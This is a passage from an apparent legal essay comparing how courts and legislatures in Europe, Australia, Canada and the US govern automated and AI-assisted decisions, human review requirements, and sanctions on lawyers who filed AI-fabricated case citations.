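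Ruling 8472, in December of the same year, went further and found no reason of principle to confine algorithms to bound decisions. The court set three conditions instead:

- **Knowability.** People must be able to find out that an automated process affects them and understand the logic it follows.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A human being must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it.
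- **Non-discrimination.** The authority must correct errors and inaccurate data that could lead the system to discriminate.

The Italian legislature has since set a stricter rule for AI. Article 14 of Law 132/2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and leaves the power to decide, and sole responsibility, with a person. This is close to the supervised delegation view and, as written, applies to trivial and serious decisions alike. But the law uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The teachers' algorithm might therefore fall outside Article 14 and remain subject only to the 2019 conditions.

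### Spain: name the responsible body

Spanish law requires much less. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 covers any administrative act that an authority performs entirely by electronic means, with no direct involvement of a public employee. The authority must first name the body responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system, and the body responsible if someone challenges the result.

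Article 41 does not mention discretion, and Covilla infers from this that Spanish authorities may automate discretionary decisions. Covilla would support their doing so where the discretion depends on correlations and predictions, such as when choosing which fruit sellers to inspect. Silence is not the strongest basis for an inference, and some Spanish scholars argue for a complete prohibition. The Spanish government's non-binding Digital Rights Charter calls for statutory authorisation and safeguards before authorities automate discretion.

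The Spanish rule deals well with the objection about accountability, because a named body is responsible for every automated act, but it does not address the objection that nobody weighed the reasons in the particular case. Someone with an unusual case knows whom to sue but has no right under Article 41 to have a person consider their circumstances before the decision is made.

### The line is moving

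Germany's states and federal government are moving away from section 35a. Bavaria left the section's restrictions out of its 2022 Digital Act, which instead requires regular checks on the algorithms and access to advice and hearings in person. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the state's parliament has now opened discretionary decisions in all administrative procedures to AI. Florian Herrmann, the minister who defended the law, named subsidies, procurement, the licensing of markets and simple building permits as sensible places to begin. He said that humans also make decisions that courts overturn. Horst Arnold, an opposition member, predicted that the law would cause so many lawsuits that it would only move the bureaucracy into the courts.

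At the federal level, the Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025) promised a legal basis for fully automated decisions. Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten* describes the interior ministry's draft, which the cabinet was due to adopt on 2 December 2026. The draft would let each authority choose to automate decisions without a specific statute for each use. Full automation would be lawful only where there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The exceptions include complex balancing decisions, cases that seriously affect fundamental rights, and reasoned requests for a closer look. The government has been more cautious about migration. According to krone.at's *KI soll Asylverfahren in Deutschland beschleunigen*, its bill on AI in asylum and visa cases leaves the final decision to human caseworkers.

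The interior ministry's draft would extend the tax code's approach to general administration. That seems sensible, since whether a decision needs a person depends more on the case than on how the law classifies the power. But if the system picks out the cases that need a person, it decides who gets human judgment, and an applicant whose unusual case looks ordinary in the data may never reach an official unless she knows to ask.

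Austria has changed its rule more abruptly. Previously, a human had to approve every formal administrative decision (Cornelißen, 2026, *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*). On 23 September 2026 the lower house of parliament voted to end that requirement. The same amendment lets authorities provide some benefits before anyone has applied for them, according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). Heute's *KI statt Beamte* reports that the new power extends to cases involving discretion and that the decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person. Recipients can object within two weeks without giving reasons, and an objection cancels the decision retroactively.

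This turns a duty on the official into an option for the citizen. The option protects people well against a fine or a fee, because an objection cancels it, at least until the authority decides again. It does less for someone who was refused a subsidy by the system, because cancelling the refusal does not pay her anything. People must also notice within two weeks that something is wrong, and those with the most complicated cases are often the least able to do so.

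### A letter that nobody had decided to send

All these rules rest on the assumption that the citizen wants a human decision, but in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the tax office relied on the absence of one.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The officer handling the request, Ian Celantano, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone, and Pintarich asked for the terms in writing to show his bank. Celantano entered some information into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it went out. The letter, in the name of a Deputy Commissioner, stated that the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 and described this as a "payout figure" that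 included interest. The bank lent Pintarich the money after seeing the letter, and he paid on the due date.

The office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it demanded another $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had misled him. Pintarich challenged that decision in court. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest when it sent the letter, so it could not use the power again to waive less.

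Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment settled both tax and interest. But he lost because they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Celantano had made up his mind to give Pintarich time to pay, but had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive so much. The judges accepted that the outcome might look unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often.

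Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the idea that a decision needs a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since several departments already left bulk decisions to automated systems. He thought a court should ask whether the officer was following the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. He compared the letter to one that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs without reading. Nobody would deny that such a letter contained a decision. Kerr also doubted that the problem would be rare, and he was concerned for the bank, which had relied on the letter to lend money and had not taken part in the case.

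The facts supported the majority on the narrow question of what Celantano had decided. But Kerr's test is better for letters that the public has to rely on, because someone who receives an official letter can read it but cannot find out what the officer was thinking when he pressed the key. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018, and comments that the finer legal points give little practical help in running a modern tax system. *'It is a bad look'*, an academic article, takes its title from a senior tax officer's verdict on the outcome.

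### Who may complain that no human decided

*Pintarich* shows a problem with the strict view. If a machine's output is not a decision until a person has made up their mind, then an agency that automates carelessly can disown whatever its systems send out, and the fewer people it involves, the easier this becomes. The lack of a proper decision protected the man the government had detained in *Adams*, but in *Pintarich* it protected the government from a promise it had made in writing.

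One solution is to let only the person affected rely on the absence of a human decision. Pintarich could then have challenged an unfavourable letter on the ground that nobody had considered his case, but the tax office could not have used the same fact against him. Under this rule, a faulty template could waive millions before anyone noticed. To correct such mistakes, agencies need a power to withdraw the decision, with some protection for people who have already acted on it, rather than the fiction that no decision exists.

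German law already works roughly like this. German scholars once had a debate similar to the one over *Pintarich*, because an administrative act normally expresses an authority's will and a program has no will. Yet German law also treats some applications as approved when an authority lets a deadline pass, and it counts traffic lights as administrative orders. Section 35a expressly recognised the fully automated act. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that scholars tend to regard an act that breaches the section as unlawful but not void, so it binds the authority until someone sets it aside. Other provisions limit the authority's power to withdraw an unlawful decision that a person has reasonably relied on.

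However, if a system exercised discretion that the law reserved for a human, its decision may be void from the start. This helps people the system refused, but people to whom it granted something could be unable to rely on the grant, as Pintarich was.

Australia's Parliament has addressed whether automated decisions legally count as decisions one statute at a time. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which treats a computer program's decision as the agency's own. Such a clause would stop an agency from disowning the program's output, but it applies only to the powers that statute covers. A broader reform, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, concerns disclosure. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and many businesses must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help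 to make, using personal information. Disclosure would not have helped Pintarich, who knew whom he was dealing with. His difficulty was that the court looked beyond the letter to whether an official had actually made a decision.

### Chinook: evidence that an officer decided

Canadian immigration cases depend on the same question, but there the government needs to show that a person did decide. Chinook, the program that came up in the *ARIHQ* arbitration case, is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that lets officers see information from many applications in one spreadsheet and helps them produce standard wording for refusals. Rejected applicants argued that the software had in effect made the decision.

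In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), the Federal Court upheld the refusal of an Iranian applicant's work permit. Justice Brown relied on evidence that a visa officer, not the Chinook software, had made the decision. He accepted the applicant's description of Chinook as artificial intelligence that had assembled material for the officer, although the immigration department denies that it is AI. In his view this made no difference, because a court should examine whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and striking it down over the use of the tool would put process above substance.

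That reasoning is sound for the display of files. An officer who reads an applicant's details in a spreadsheet has delegated no more than one who reads them in a paper folder arranged by a clerk. It is less convincing for the refusal wording, because the standard sentences a program supplies may not reflect the officer's actual reasons. Immigration lawyers also complained that the department did not keep the working spreadsheets, which would have shown how officers had dealt with the files. A tool that offers a verdict on each case would be even less like a folder. American officials used ChatGPT in something like that way when choosing which humanities grants to cancel, and those cancellations are the subject of *American Council of Learned Societies v NEH*.

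In both *Pintarich* and *Haghshenas*, the result depended on what had gone on in an official's mind, and the agency was the party that could produce evidence of it. The tax office won *Pintarich* with Celantano's testimony that he had not made a decision, while the immigration department won *Haghshenas* with evidence that an officer had made one. Two cases don't establish a pattern, and both findings may well have been correct. But a test that depends on an official's state of mind favours the agency, unless the agency has to keep a record from the time of the decision and let the applicant see it.

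## Delegation allowed to deployers who understand and supervise the system

*Pintarich* depended on whether an official had reached a conclusion in their own mind. Under most recent legislation on automated decisions, the test is instead whether a suitable person could have changed the result. On this view, a deployer may let a system do part of the judging if a competent person can understand, question and reverse what it produces.

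People already delegate to each other on these terms. A hospital consultant may let a junior doctor examine a patient and propose a diagnosis, and nobody thinks she has abandoned her job, provided she knows roughly how good the junior is, hears his reasoning and can order another test. The Federal Court reasoned similarly in *Morton*, the salmon-farming case, where the minister was free to delegate but had set no usable criteria and kept no control.

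The general argument against delegating to AI also does not apply to a holder who understands and supervises the system, because she can grasp the reasons for a decision when the system may not, and can answer for the decision if it is bad. Legislators also have a practical reason to favor this view, because they can impose its requirements on employers and lenders, whom the Latin maxim does not cover.

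Defenders of the strict view object that a supervisor starts from a conclusion she did not reach herself, while enthusiasts for automation object that her corrections may make the results worse. Experiments on human oversight are relevant to both objections, but legislators have mostly assumed that supervision works if the supervisor is competent, and have concentrated on defining competence.

### Reviewing decisions and supervising systems

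Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A deployer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards, as the French bill of 2018 did.

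The UK inherited article 22 but loosened it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR in February 2026. Deployers may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. In practice, a British applicant who is refused by an automated decision often has to request human intervention afterwards.

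The EU's AI Act deals with the system. Most of its duties attach to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 binds providers, who must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it are able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants
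- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and suspend its use when necessary. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) argues that this oversight must be more than symbolic for public authorities to keep their discretion and remain accountable.

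However, neither article requires a person to look at every decision before it takes effect. A bank could probably comply by appointing a trained employee who watches the approval rates of its credit-scoring system, looks into odd results and can switch the system off. Someone refused a loan would have to rely on article 22 of the GDPR to get her own case reviewed. The AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in the street. Two competent people must usually confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

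The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also gave deployers more time to prepare by postponing articles 14 and 26 of the Act, because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were running late. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer that starts using a CV-ranking system in November 2027 and never changes it significantly might therefore never come under either article.

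The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to AI systems at every risk level. Article 4 used to require deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Deployers now have to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reason is that the stricter duty burdened smaller companies in particular. The change may be fair to a small business that uses a chatbot to write adverts, but until December 2027 it also leaves the AI Act with no firm requirement that the person supervising a recruitment system understands it.

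The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, has the strictest rule. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of decisions that a system took or supported, and to a reply within two weeks if they ask for a review. The directive doesn't cover a warehouse worker whose employer uses similar software, so she must rely on the GDPR and, eventually, the AI Act.

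### California and Colorado

The United States has no federal equivalent of article 22, and the states have begun to write their own. California's rules on automated decision-making technology come from its privacy regulator, whose reasons are in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply where technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if she:

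- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output together with other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

A business without such a reviewer must notify people before it uses the technology, explain its logic to those who ask and let them opt out. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, points out that a business need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. It also need not offer one for hiring if it uses the technology solely to assess whether a candidate can do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate. So these rules could allow a company to reject a candidate without any person considering her application, before or after the decision.

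California's second law protects people who already have a job. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses" Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies on one "primarily" must have a human corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for that decision.

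This last rule makes an output unusable if nobody can verify it. Suppose a warehouse's system flags a packer as a probable thief because of how she moves around the building and when she takes her breaks. Her manager checks the stock, asks her colleagues and finds nothing. The employer may not discipline her based on the flag, however accurate the system has been. An employee can answer an allegation about missing stock much more easily than one about a pattern that nobody can describe, though an advocate of letting machines decide would say the rule wastes good evidence.

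The rule is weaker where the system measures something. Suppose the system reports that the packer has fallen below her target, and the manager confirms this from her scanner's logs. If the scanner was faulty, the logs will match the report because the report was based on them. SB 947 allows this check, since a reviewer may corroborate a decision using the data that went into the output. An article on the Act in the National Law Review advises employers to confirm that reviewers can "independently verify" each output, which is good advice but more than the statute requires. The word "corroborate" also points the reviewer towards evidence that supports the decision, and most personnel files contain something negative that could be used as support.

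Earlier drafts of SB 947 covered "workers" and the "deactivation" of their accounts. The final version covers employees, so it probably leaves out most app-based drivers, whom California law generally treats as contractors. European law has the opposite gap.

Colorado's law has the most careful definition of a reviewer. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI Act that was about to take effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the replacement a lighter-touch regime. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training in conducting reviews. She must consider the available relevant primary evidence, such as a candidate's actual application, and have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the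 principal factors that produced it. She must also be someone who "does not default to the system output".

The definition is better than the right to review that comes with it. A person gets this review only if she asks for it after an adverse outcome, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that turns down thousands of small loan applications a week could argue that reviewing each one would cost more than the loans are worth. The attorney general is due to adopt rules on these reviews by 1 January 2027, and the strength of the right will depend largely on how far those rules let deployers refuse a review because of its cost.

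Enforcement is uncertain too. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that the federal Department of Justice joined a lawsuit against the earlier Colorado statute, and that in April a court approved an agreed order that also covers the statute's replacement. Under the order, the attorney general may not bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The plaintiff has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to file that request. Deployers will therefore have duties from January that nobody can enforce at first.

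The laws differ in scope as follows.

| Law | Applies from | Scope | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, article 22 | 2018 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Decisions in which a person takes a real part; exceptions for contract, consent and authorising laws |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | The human may come in only afterwards, on request |
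| EU AI Act, articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses); 2 August 2028 (products) | High-risk systems | Systems outside the list; many older systems; no review of every decision |
| EU Platform Work Directive | 2 December 2026 (deadline for national laws) | People who work through apps, including the self-employed | Ordinary workplaces |
| California's automated decision rules | 1 January 2027 | Decisions by larger businesses on jobs, housing, education, lending and healthcare without a qualifying reviewer | Scores that a qualifying reviewer considers; insurance; public bodies |
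| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Hiring; workplaces whose union agreement waives the Act; some defence and aviation work |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Systems that materially influence decisions in seven fields, including jobs, lending and housing | Many insurers and healthcare bodies; fraud prevention; no right for individuals to sue under the Act |

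Kastanas and Pavlidis describe a problem with the AI Act's list. A provider can avoid the high-risk duties for a listed system by showing that it is harmless in practice, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But the duties do not automatically extend to an unlisted system that turns out to affect people severely. An example could be a general-purpose chatbot that a caseworker informally consults about whom to investigate, if nobody intended it for that purpose.

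### What a supervisor has to understand

All these laws require some understanding of the system, but people use "understand" for at least four kinds of knowledge. The earlier example of the housing officer, whose file has a risk score of 31 and a threshold of 40, illustrates how much they differ.

A reviewer might understand a system by knowing its code. For a machine learning system, this would include the numerical weights that training produced, but reading them would tell her almost nothing about the person whose case she is reviewing. Colorado expressly lets developers withhold source code and model weights from reviewers. This hardly hinders the reviewer, though an outside auditor might find them useful.

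Knowing the system's purpose and limits is more useful. If the supplier built the score to predict hospital admissions over the next year, it measures something different from the vulnerability the statute requires her to assess. If the system uses only tick-box answers, the score does not reflect his doctor's letter. Article 14 of the AI Act and the Colorado definition both focus on this kind of knowledge. It is easy to provide, and she cannot sensibly use the score without it.

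She might also know how often the system is wrong. Suppose experienced officers reassess 200 applicants who scored below 40 and find that 24 of them (12 per cent) were vulnerable after all. Of the 20 who had both a mental illness and a chronic physical one, as this man does, 9 were vulnerable. A low score was therefore wrong for 45 per cent of applicants like him, compared with about 8 per cent of the other 180, so the overall figure of 12 per cent would have misled her. Twenty files is a small sample, but it gives her good reason to put little weight on his score.

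Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The American laws do not require anyone to give the reviewer comparable information. Colorado's reference to "material limitations" might cover a high error rate for a particular group, but a supplier could satisfy it with a vague warning that results may vary.

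Finally, she might know the reasons for the score in this case. She can learn from error rates that the system does badly with people like him, but not whether it is wrong about him. If she could see that it had counted his depression and his diabetes separately and ignored how each makes the other worse, she could identify the mistake and explain it in her letter. Colorado's "principal factors" come close to this, but a list of factors is not a reason, because "depression, diabetes, age 44" does not show why they add up to 31 and not 60. A system can also produce a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached the result.

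The kind of understanding a supervisor needs depends on how she uses the output. If the council used the score only to decide which files to read first, knowing the error rates would be enough, since somebody would still read every file. But an officer who refuses an application has to give reasons that fit the applicant, which requires more than knowing the system's error rate and purpose.

The officer does not always have to get those reasons from the system, though. She can assess the man from his file and then compare her result with the score. SB 947 relies on this alternative, because the reviewer does not have to know how the system produced its output if other evidence supports it. But an officer who fully reassesses every applicant saves no time by using the system, so in practice deployers will want her to reassess only some of them, and somebody has to choose which.

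### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Suppliers often refuse to give deployers the information they need. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided whether that refusal excuses the deployer. South Wales Police had been scanning crowds in Cardiff with cameras that compared faces against a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, went to court after coming within range of the cameras in the city centre and again at a protest.

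Bridges won on several grounds, one of which concerned bias. The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Facial recognition software can make more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities if its developers trained it on too few of their faces. The manufacturer would not disclose details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not enable the police to perform their own duty, which the court called "non-delegable". The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased, and the court saw no clear evidence that it was.

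The police had also pointed out that an officer looked at every match before anyone approached a member of the public. This did not reassure the court, because people misidentify faces too. Supervised delegation needs someone to examine the results as a whole. A person who checks individual outputs may correct some errors, but she sees only the matches that the system shows her and is badly placed to notice that it produces more false ones for Black women than for white men.

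A deployer can measure a system's error rates without access to the supplier's secrets. The National Physical Laboratory later tested the facial recognition software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police on volunteers whose identities it knew. In 2023 it reported no statistically significant differences in accuracy between ethnic groups at the settings the forces used, although at lower settings the system produced more false matches for Black people. The police could have obtained these error rates without reading the code.

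*Bridges* rests on a duty that binds British public authorities and others carrying out public functions, so it does not help most people turned down by a private lender or employer. The new American laws allow more secrecy. Neither California's automated decision rules nor Colorado's law makes a business disclose trade secrets to the people affected. In Colorado, a developer that withholds information the deployer needs for its notices must say so, but the law does not require the deployer to stop using the system. On the reasoning in *Bridges*, a deployer that cannot find out what it needs to know can test the system itself or buy a different one.

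### Adding a reviewer to escape the rules

Several of these laws, including Article 22 of the GDPR and the British and Californian rules, apply only when no human took a real part in the decision. Deployers can therefore put a person at the end of the process to approve what the system proposes, and argue that the rules no longer apply. One compliance guide in the National Law Review explains that California businesses with sufficient human involvement can avoid the rules' "burdensome compliance activities." The advice is correct, and a business that follows it honestly will have a competent reviewer, but one that follows it with minimal effort will only have someone sign off on the system's proposals.

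Regulators have responded by defining what counts as human review. The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 guidelines that a deployer cannot avoid article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the system's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. California's three-part test also defines human review, but in a binding rule. The EU's Court of Justice made article 22 harder to avoid in *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, and Dutch judges have examined the role of human reviewers in disputes between Uber and its drivers.

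California's regulator also made the rules easier to avoid by narrowing the technology they cover. Its first draft, from November 2024, included technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency dropped this after public comments. In its final statement, it said it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses without any human involvement, simplify compliance and bring the rules closer to those elsewhere, and that it may revisit the definition. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the result resembles the GDPR's focus on fully automated decisions and is narrower than Colorado's existing privacy act. If a private landlord used the housing officer's score, the draft would have covered it, but the final rules do not if the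 person reading the score passes the test.

The regulators' answer is right in principle. If a reviewer understands the output, weighs it against other evidence and has the power to reject it, the deployer has done what the supervised delegation view requires, and there is less need for an opt-out. But the deployer judges its own reviewer. A California landlord that decides its staff qualify need not send the notice these rules would otherwise require. A rejected applicant may then never learn that a system scored her, so she would not know to complain if the person who signed the rejection never looked at her file.

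Colorado avoids this problem because its duties apply whenever an output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, whether or not a human signs at the end. The landlord would have to tell applicants about the system in advance and explain its role to rejected applicants. The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. Deployers will probably describe many products that way, but that description is hard to defend for a tool that produces a score or a recommendation.

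SB 947 instead shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows that an automated system was used to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that a human corroborated the result. In *Pintarich* and *Haghshenas*, the agency held the evidence about what its officer had done. A California employer in the same position will lose if it kept no evidence. The clause begins with "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and omits dismissals, apparently by mistake, and employers may try to exploit the omission. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, and lawmakers removed a right for workers to sue that earlier drafts had included.

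None of the three American laws specifies how much time a reviewer should have. Even with training, information and full authority to depart from the score, the housing officer would do little more than sign if she had two dozen files to finish by the evening. Article 26 of the AI Act requires "necessary support", which might include time. The Platform Work Directive more explicitly requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including overriding the system. Few other laws address that risk, yet a reviewer with the authority to reverse a score may be afraid to do so if her manager counts how often she disagrees with the system.

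## Lawyers and company directors: checking as a personal duty

Few lawyers or company directors have ever done all their own work. Partners use trainees and paralegals, solicitors send drafting to barristers, and boards depend on managers and auditors. Both professions therefore had rules about delegation long before AI systems could do any of the work. Under those rules, a person may delegate work but must still check anything that carries their name. Courts have mostly applied these rules to AI unchanged.

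The rule for lawyers is looser than the one for judges. The arbitrator in *ARIHQ* went wrong by delegating his reasons, whereas a lawyer can let someone else write her whole argument. Her opponent has no right to an argument she wrote herself, but the court must be able to trust what she submits.

### What an American signature certifies

The main American authority arose from a copyright suit over a film script. Northern Calloway sued Marvel Entertainment and others, and his lawyer, Ray LeFlore, signed papers alleging that the defendants had forged Calloway's signature on the documents that gave them the rights. The trial judge found that the forgery claim had no basis and that LeFlore had not investigated it properly. The judge imposed a penalty of $100,000, half on LeFlore and half on his firm.

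In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a law firm could not be punished for a court paper one of its lawyers had signed. They thought the punishment should fall on the signer because the duty to check the paper was personal. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure required a lawyer to sign each court paper in her own name. Her signature certified that she had read it and, after reasonable inquiry, believed it was well grounded in fact and law. Justice Scalia wrote that the signer cannot leave this to a trusted subordinate or a partner, because signing certifies that "he personally has applied his own judgment".

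Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that firms would monitor their lawyers better if they also had to pay. The rule-makers adopted his position in 1993, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, but they kept the signer's own duty to inquire. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), the first well-known case about invented citations, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the result without checking it. The judge made both lawyers and their firm jointly liable for $5,000.

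Rule 11 is less strict than the term "non-delegable" suggests. Under the official notes to the 1983 version, a court may consider how much time the signer had, whether he depended on his client for the facts and whether he relied on another lawyer. A partner who has a careful associate look up the citations has probably made a reasonable inquiry. The lawyer in the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York failed to make one. He let other people file papers under his court login that he had neither written nor reviewed, according to the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. One brief still contained a line offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge recommended sanctions partly because the lawyer had abandoned his duties under Rule 11, and treated the AI drafting as evidence of that.

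The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' general ethical duties to generative AI. Lawyers may use it, but may not rely on it alone for tasks that need professional judgment. According to a passage quoted by Vaquill AI, a legal data company, the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many contracts. If she has compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she need not read every contract herself. Under the profession's guidance, then, lawyers can sometimes test the tool instead of checking each output.

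### Who drafted, who signed and who was punished in Haringey

The leading English case is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Haringey council had decided that Frederick Ayinde did not have a priority need for housing, and he wanted somewhere to stay while it reviewed that decision. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training), who drafted and signed the grounds of his claim.

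Forey's document cited five cases that did not exist. One had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house Ayinde during the review, although the statute provides only that it "may" do so.

The council's solicitor reported in February 2025 that he could not find the cases. Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre, asked Forey for copies several times but never received any. Forey drafted a reply describing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and telling the council it was owed no further explanation. Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the centre and supervised Hussain, told her to change "I" to "we" and send it.

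The council had housed Ayinde by the time a judge heard its application for costs. The judge still ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. This duty therefore differs from medical negligence, where a patient has to prove injury. The case then went to two senior judges who deal with lawyers' misconduct.

Forey denied using AI to do her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that both would be contempt of court. They decided not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and partly because the people who trained and supervised her might also have been at fault. They referred her to the barristers' regulator and Amadigwe to the solicitors' regulator, and found that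 Hussain had done nothing wrong.

Under the judgment, lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, as they would a trainee's work, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone else who did. However, the questions the court listed about Amadigwe concerned his response to the council's warning and whether he had made sure that Forey was competent, not his failure to look up her citations before filing them. The court may have been less troubled by a solicitor who trusts a specialist barrister than by one who carries on trusting her after a clear warning.

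The court was much harsher in a second case decided in the same judgment, where a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. The client, who was claiming £89.4 million, had done the research partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had copied it into a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading it. The court called it extraordinary for a lawyer to rely on a client for the law, though lawyers commonly rely on clients for the facts.

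### When another AI does the checking

Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case, *Flycatcher v Affable Avenue*, in which the defendant's lawyer found cases through internet searches and put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, his answer contained another false citation, and so did a later draft reply.

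Judge Failla did not object to the use of AI in legal research and writing. She found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith because he kept refusing to verify his filings, and she entered default judgment against his client. In October 2026 she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, a lighter penalty than the one his client suffered.

His three rounds of review were worthless because no round compared the citations with a law report. A program that looks up each reference in an official database does make this kind of check, and Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the main public record of such incidents, advertises one. Using such a program seems no worse than asking a trainee to look the cases up. The signer would still have to satisfy herself that each genuine case supports her argument, because the program would not check that.

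### How many cases, and what they cost

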